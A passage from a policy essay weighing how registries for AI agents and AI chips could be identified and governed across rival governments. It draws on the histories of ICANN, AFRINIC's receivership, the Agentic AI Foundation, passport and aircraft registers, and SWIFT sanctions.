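An agent that offers a service meets most of the five conditions. It depends on its name, and an honest operator gains nothing by staying out of the registry. Another program can check the agent's record in a fraction of a second. Anyone can create an agent, but every domain name comes from a registry under the common root, so two agents can't have the same name.

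A domain name identifies a service and its operator, not the software, so an agent's lasting identity is less secure than it looks. The operator can replace the model behind hotels.example.com overnight. If the operator forgets to renew the domain, a stranger can register it and inherit the agent's reputation. A transparency log would help customers notice either change.

Many agents offer no service to strangers. They compare prices, fill in forms, collect web pages or send messages, and they start every contact themselves. Like web browsers, they don't need a domain name. In the formula *s* × *V* > *c*, their value depends on the sites they visit, but few of those sites refuse unregistered visitors (*s* is low), so they gain little by registering. Agents that send spam, buy up concert tickets or probe websites for weaknesses are also in this group, and their operators have good reasons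 to stay anonymous.

Websites could raise *s* by turning away agents that don't identify themselves. An agent can identify itself by signing each request with a secret key and naming the domain where the website can find the matching public key, as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has done since 2025. Email offers a precedent. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to prove which domain their messages came from, and legitimate senders had to comply because the two companies run so many mailboxes. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, could have a similar influence over agents.

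An agent that proves which domain it belongs to can still be malicious, however, because a spammer can buy a new domain for a few dollars and sign every message correctly. Identification helps mainly because a website can record how each domain's agents behaved and block the bad ones, though their operator can then buy another domain.

Website owners also disagree about whether they want agents. A small hotel may welcome any agent that brings a paying customer, while a newspaper may want to block those that copy its articles. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent visited Amazon's store without identifying itself. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a user should have the same rights as the user.

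### The price of refusing anonymous agents

An agent that a website refuses can pose as a person by running an ordinary browser from a home connection, so the website has to guess which visitors are human. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site gets 900,000 visits from people and 40,000 from agents posing as people. If its filter catches 90% of the agents' visits and wrongly blocks 1% of the people's, it blocks 36,000 visits from agents and 9,000 from people. One in five blocked visits is then from a person. If agents improve until the filter catches only half of their visits, that share rises to almost one in three.

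The site could avoid guessing by making everyone identify themselves, but then people could no longer read or shop anonymously. Signatures also reduce anonymity, though less severely. If each user's agent has its own key, websites can compare records and link that user's visits to a clinic, a union and a newspaper. If the AI company signs for all its users with one key, their visits are harder to link, but the company still knows where its agents went.

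Anonymous tokens offer a way around this. A company that knows the user's identity signs a token without seeing its serial number, and the agent later gives the token to a website. The website can verify the company's signature, but the website and the company can't work out which user the token came from, even together. This protects honest users, but it also prevents anyone from tracing a fraud to the person responsible. The private but recoverable identities that Nemethi describes would make fraud traceable, but somebody would have to hold the list of names, and a thief or a government could try to obtain it.

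Refusal would also favour large companies. A website that accepts agents only from a short list of well-known providers blocks most spam, but it also blocks researchers, archives and new price-comparison services. Someone who runs an open model at home could sign requests with a personal domain name, but the short list would still exclude that agent. If the website accepted any domain instead, it would also admit spammers' agents.

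## Who could run such a registry across rival governments?

ICANN runs the root that agents' domain names depend on, but no organisation has the same role for chips or models. If one did, American and Chinese officials would both want to know what the other side could do with it. That would depend largely on who controls the master key at the top of the chain of signatures, because whoever controls it can vouch for every key below it, or stop doing so. Four kinds of organisation could run the registry.

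| Arrangement | Who holds the master key | Who can strike an entry | Who pays | What happens when a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private non-profit, such as ICANN | The non-profit | Its staff, under its policies, or a court in its home country | Registrants | It has to persuade others to use a rival list |
| Treaty body | A secretariat, or several governments jointly | Governments, by whatever vote the treaty sets | Governments | Inspections stop and its entries go out of date |
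| Industry consortium | The companies, or a foundation they fund | A board that the biggest funders control | Member companies | It loses its vote but can copy anything open |
| National registers that recognise each other | Each government, for its own register | Each government, for its own entries | Each government or its registrants | Others stop accepting its entries, and the rest carry on |

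### How the US let go of ICANN

Until 1998 a few computer scientists ran the domain name registries informally, but disputes about trademarks and new domain endings became too large for them to handle. The Clinton administration invited internet users to form a private corporation because it wanted neither national regulation nor an intergovernmental body. Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who took part in the arguments that followed, describes them in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us*, an interview by Hendrix (2025).

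The US Commerce Department told ICANN to let members help elect its board. When ICANN held an election, voters chose several of its critics. The rest of the board sidelined them, and ICANN later abolished the elections. Few people trusted ICANN to govern itself, so the department kept its oversight, and other governments objected that a supposedly private body answered to one of them. Pressure to end this oversight grew after Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance in 2013, although the surveillance had not involved control of ICANN. In 2014 the US announced that it would give up its oversight if ICANN became more accountable. Opponents such as Senator Ted Cruz said this would give Russia and China control of the internet, but the handover went ahead in 2016.

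In February 2022, days after Russia's invasion, Ukraine's government asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domain endings, and ICANN refused. Mueller cites the refusal as evidence of neutrality and considers non-state governance of registries "clearly preferable to the alternatives", according to Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*. He is probably right about domain names, but ICANN also had a practical reason to refuse. Russia had passed a law in 2019 to set up its own national domain system, and other governments might have done the same if ICANN had shown that the common root could be used against a country.

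### Sharing the master key

ICANN keeps the DNS root's master key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. Staff can use the key only at a filmed ceremony, where at least three of seven volunteers from several countries must help activate the device, so no employee can sign a false entry alone. But both sites are under American law, and the volunteers can exert influence mainly by refusing to take part.

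Rival governments could share control of a registry. Suppose seven organisations each hold a key, two American, two Chinese and three from other countries, and a change takes effect when *k* of them sign. Any 8 − *k* holders can then block a change by refusing to sign. If *k* is 5, the five non-Chinese holders could delete a Chinese entry over China's objection. If *k* is 6, they would need a Chinese signature, but China could also block any addition. The registry could avoid this by requiring three signatures to add an entry and six to delete one. Any three holders could still add a false entry, though a transparency log would at least make it visible.

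Each regional internet registry has its own master key for route authorisations, which also limits the damage. If a registry withdrew a network's certificate, routers would treat its routes as unknown, and most would still carry them. The registry could do more harm by authorising someone else to announce the addresses, since the rightful holder's routes would then be invalid.

### A registry in receivership

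AFRINIC's crisis began with a dispute over 6,291,456 addresses. The registry had allocated them in four blocks, starting in July 2013, to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company owned by the businessman Lu Heng, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*. At 2026 prices the addresses would be worth about $190 million to $250 million, compared with AFRINIC's fee income of about $6 million in 2021.

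AFRINIC tried to take back Cloud Innovation's addresses in 2021. ARIN (2021), its North American counterpart, thought AFRINIC appeared entitled to do so, because Cloud Innovation mostly leased the addresses to others instead of using them to connect its own customers. CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* links Cloud Innovation to 81% of the AFRINIC addresses that measurements found in use outside Africa. But AFRINIC is a company in Mauritius, and Cloud Innovation obtained a court order there that blocked the recovery.

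In September 2023 the Supreme Court of Mauritius put AFRINIC into receivership, under an official who was to protect its assets and organise board elections. An election failed in 2025, and Cloud Innovation asked the court to dissolve the registry. ICANN (2025) warned members to be careful about signing powers of attorney that would let others make decisions for them. A later vote produced a board, and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, said that candidates its coalition had endorsed won seven of the eight seats.

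AFRINIC is working again, but its future is uncertain. *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town* (Tredger, 2026) reports that it has a board chair and held a public policy meeting in Cape Town in November 2026. AFRINIC was still in receivership in late October, according to CircleID's *Who Still Governs Africa's Internet Resources?*. A judge told CircleID contributor Emmanuel Vitus that the petition to dissolve AFRINIC should return to court in February 2027, though Vitus found no published order with that date.

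The two sides also disagree about who belongs on AFRINIC's list of members. Mauritius's company registrar listed Cloud Innovation as a member from 9 October 2026, and on 29 October the receiver demanded that the registrar remove it. Cloud Innovation says a June 2025 court order requires the entry (Williams 2026, *Cloud Innovation says Mauritius register lists it as AFRINIC member*). A proposed new constitution may settle some of these questions, but CircleID's *AFRINIC’s Constitution Is Africa’s Next Internet Stress Test* warns that the constitution must guard against insiders as well as outside capture.

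African networks stayed online because routers don't consult a registry to forward traffic. Operators that needed new addresses had more reason to worry.

Lu blames the way regional registries are set up. In CircleID's *When Registry Power Detaches From Liability, It Detaches From Reality*, Lu points out that they can revoke addresses worth millions, but ARIN and AFRINIC cap their liability at six months of fees or $100, whichever is greater. ARIN's John Curran replies in the comments that registries are accountable because their members elect the boards and the community writes the policies. Lu has an obvious interest in weaker registries, but Curran's answer depends on working elections, and AFRINIC went years without them.

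A chip registry would face larger claims. If it wrongly removed 50,000 chips that cost $40,000 each and the owner couldn't use them, $2 billion of equipment would sit idle. The clerical work would be easier to pay for, though inspections would cost extra. A yearly fee of $2 per H100-equivalent would raise about $44 million from the world's stock at the end of 2025, more than the $33 million ARIN budgeted for 2025.

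### What can a wronged applicant do?

Sophia Bekele, whose company applied to run .africa, thinks ICANN's record of disputes should discourage people from copying ICANN. An applicant who believes ICANN has broken its own rules can ask an outside panel to review the decision. In the CircleID article *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, Bekele counts more than a dozen such reviews since 2012 and says they cost millions of dollars in legal fees. Bekele's company won its review, but a US court later refused to hear the rest of its evidence. Another applicant won $235,000 in fees, but ICANN still denied its applications for .inc, .llc and .llp. A dispute over .persiangulf had lasted eleven years when people noticed that the claimant company no longer existed.

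These complaints show that an applicant can win a review and still not get the domain name. They come from people who lost, so they aren't evidence of how often ICANN decides wrongly.

Bekele was replying to Charles Mok, who had written that a world with one internet doesn't need one AI. Mok answered that he had never meant ICANN as a model for AI, though Bekele found a 2024 post in which Mok called it a "potential model". Mok now argues more narrowly that AI governance should include civil society from the start, as ICANN did, even if imperfectly. He also complains in CircleID that most people in AI governance have never thought about how the internet is governed. Global Network Initiative's *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* makes a similar complaint.

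Mok's lesson is useful for a registry of names, where users and small firms can spot unfair rules. It would be less useful for a registry of chips, because governments are the ones who could wreck it.

### What a treaty would add

Governments usually give international organisations immunity from national courts, so a treaty body could avoid the kind of lawsuits that disrupted AFRINIC. But a company that it treated unfairly would then need another tribunal to hear its complaint, or it would be worse off than Bekele's company was.

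The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, keeps a treaty-based registry of the radio frequencies each country's satellites use. The US, China and Russia all file entries because satellites on the same frequency can interfere with each other's signals. Chips don't interfere with each other, so a treaty to register them would have to give governments another reason to report.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) weigh a single global institution against many smaller ones in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*. A central body has more political power, and poorer countries can attend one set of meetings more easily than many. But it takes longer to create. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while 125 parties later needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A central body can also be brittle, because lobbyists have only one target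 and a failure affects everything it covers.

Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off between broad membership and strict rules. A chip register for American allies could require surprise inspections but would leave out China, while one that China joined would probably have weaker rules. They conclude that a well-designed central body could help, but a bad one that nobody could replace might be worse than leaving governance fragmented.

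*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a body that would set safety standards and might check compliance. It might also control inputs by managing or monitoring models, computing power and data. The paper's only existing example of input control is the export controls that the US, Japan and the Netherlands use against China. The paper suggests that countries could get access to advanced AI or computing power in return for joining, or that members could refuse AI imports from countries without a certificate. China might accept inspections in return for advanced chips, but the US would then have to sell the chips that its current policy withholds.

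Ho and colleagues also expect governments to fear that others will cheat in secret and that inspectors will spy. A treaty can't stop a member from leaving. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and international inspectors have had no access since 2009. Members can also apply pressure by withholding money. The US stopped paying UNESCO in 2011, after the agency admitted Palestine.

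Mueller doubts that states will agree, because they are security and economic rivals. He also told Hendrix that purely private institutions don't seem able to impose hard regulation. According to Bekele, 88 signatories, including the US and China, endorsed a declaration on AI at a summit in India in February 2026, but the US delegation there rejected "global governance of AI".

In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) also argues that "AI" is a loose label for computing devices, networks, data and software, so such a body would have to control almost all computing. Cihon and colleagues answer that "environment" and "energy" are hard to define too, yet countries have ministries for both. Mueller's objection is stronger against a general AI agency than against a register of one kind of chip, because a treaty could define that chip by its performance.

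### Eight companies and two lifetime posts

An industry consortium can move faster than a treaty body. In December 2025 Anthropic gave its Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares its governance with that of the IETF.

Anyone can take part in the IETF, and its working groups decide by rough consensus, which they sometimes judge by how loudly people hum. Ten volunteers, drawn at random from regular participants, choose most of the leaders. Twenty eligible participants can start a process to remove a leader. Even so, the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of draft standards from 2010 to 2019.

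The Agentic AI Foundation gives most of its power to its biggest funders. Its eight top-tier members, all American companies, each appoint one person to the governing board: Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The next tier shares one seat, and the lower tiers have none. The charter allows at most eight top-tier members, and for the first three years Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter. MCP has two lead maintainers with lifetime appointments, and only they can propose changes to how it is governed.

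Bucknall and colleagues don't accuse anyone of abusing these powers, and they accept that concentrated control might help MCP become secure sooner. Unhappy members could copy the protocol and develop it separately, but most companies that might back a rival already support MCP.

A Chinese developer can use MCP without trusting the foundation, because the specification is public. It would need to trust the same eight companies much more if they could remove its agents or chips from a list that customers relied on. A registry could partly address this by using a random draw like the IETF's. The IETF limits how many of the ten volunteers may come from one employer, and a registry could set a similar limit for each country.

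### Passports and aircraft

Countries already recognise each other's registers of people and planes. Each government signs the chips in its own passports with its own key, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) runs a directory where governments can exchange the certificates needed to check them. The US, China and Russia all take part. There is no common master key, so governments don't have to agree on who controls it, and a country that distrusts another's passports can refuse them.

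Aircraft are more like AI chips, because they are expensive machines that companies often lease across borders. Under a 1944 treaty, no aircraft may be on two countries' registers at once. After Western sanctions in 2022, Russia put hundreds of foreign-owned planes on its own register, although many were still on Bermuda's. Bermuda suspended their safety certificates, and the planes risked seizure in much of the world but could still fly inside Russia.

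National chip registers could work in a similar way. If an exporter shipped 10,000 chips from the US to Malaysia, the American register would close each chip's entry only after the Malaysian register had opened a new one. If Malaysia recorded only 9,600, both governments would know which 400 to look for. But this check works only for chips that cross a border between countries that keep honest registers. If China's register left out half of Huawei's chips, no other country would have entries to compare it with.

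A country would also lose less by leaving a chip registry than by leaving an aircraft registry, because planes that fly abroad need other countries to accept their registration, while data centres stay in one country. The main loss would come later, if other members stopped selling it chips.

### American keys in Chinese data centres

A registry based on keys built into chips would depend on the companies that install the keys, and for most AI chips those companies are American. Nvidia could certify a key that wasn't in any chip, which would let a fake chip pass as real. It could also keep copies of real keys and use them to respond to checks on chips it didn't have. The US government could order Nvidia to revoke certificates, and working chips in Chinese data centres would then fail every check.

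China's government already has such suspicions. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shut-off features in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them.

A transparency log of every certificate would make extra or revoked ones visible. Each chip could also create a second key when it arrived, which the buyer's government would certify. An American revocation then wouldn't remove the chip from the buyer's own register. But Nvidia's circuits would still create and store that key. To trust it, Chinese experts would have to examine designs that Nvidia treats as trade secrets, and American experts would need the same access to Huawei's.

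These worries matter less for a registry of names than for a registry of chips. If a worldwide register gave each model version or agent a number, China would lose nothing when an American company got one. An accurate list of chips would show each country how much computing power the other has and where it is, which is useful in an arms race and, in a war, for choosing targets. If whoever ran the list also decided who could buy more chips, they could determine which country fell behind.

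### Could a clerk refuse to punish?

A registry's founders might try to reassure everyone by limiting it to clerical work. It would record chips and their owners but have no power to ration or switch off anything. ICANN's refusal in 2022 suggests that a registry can keep to such a mandate, but other organisations have had less freedom to refuse.

SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks, also has a narrow technical role. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 and Russian ones in 2022 because European law required it to. Russia and China had each built an alternative by then, though neither matched SWIFT's reach. RIPE NCC, based in the Netherlands, has to freeze the registrations of members under EU sanctions. Those members can keep using their addresses but can't transfer them or get more. Freezing is milder than deletion, but it still lets one region's foreign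 policy affect a supposedly neutral list.

A chip register would face more pressure than any of these, because keeping chips from rivals is the main reason governments want one. Its founders could protect it somewhat by putting it in a neutral country, dividing control of its cryptographic keys among several holders, and marking entries as disputed instead of deleting them. An international agreement could also exempt its record-keeping from sanctions.

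Even if the registry's staff never removed an entry, governments could use the list to punish the people on it. The US could see that a data centre in Malaysia belonged to a Chinese company and refuse its next order. The owner would have the same reason to register under a false name as if the registry had imposed the penalty itself.
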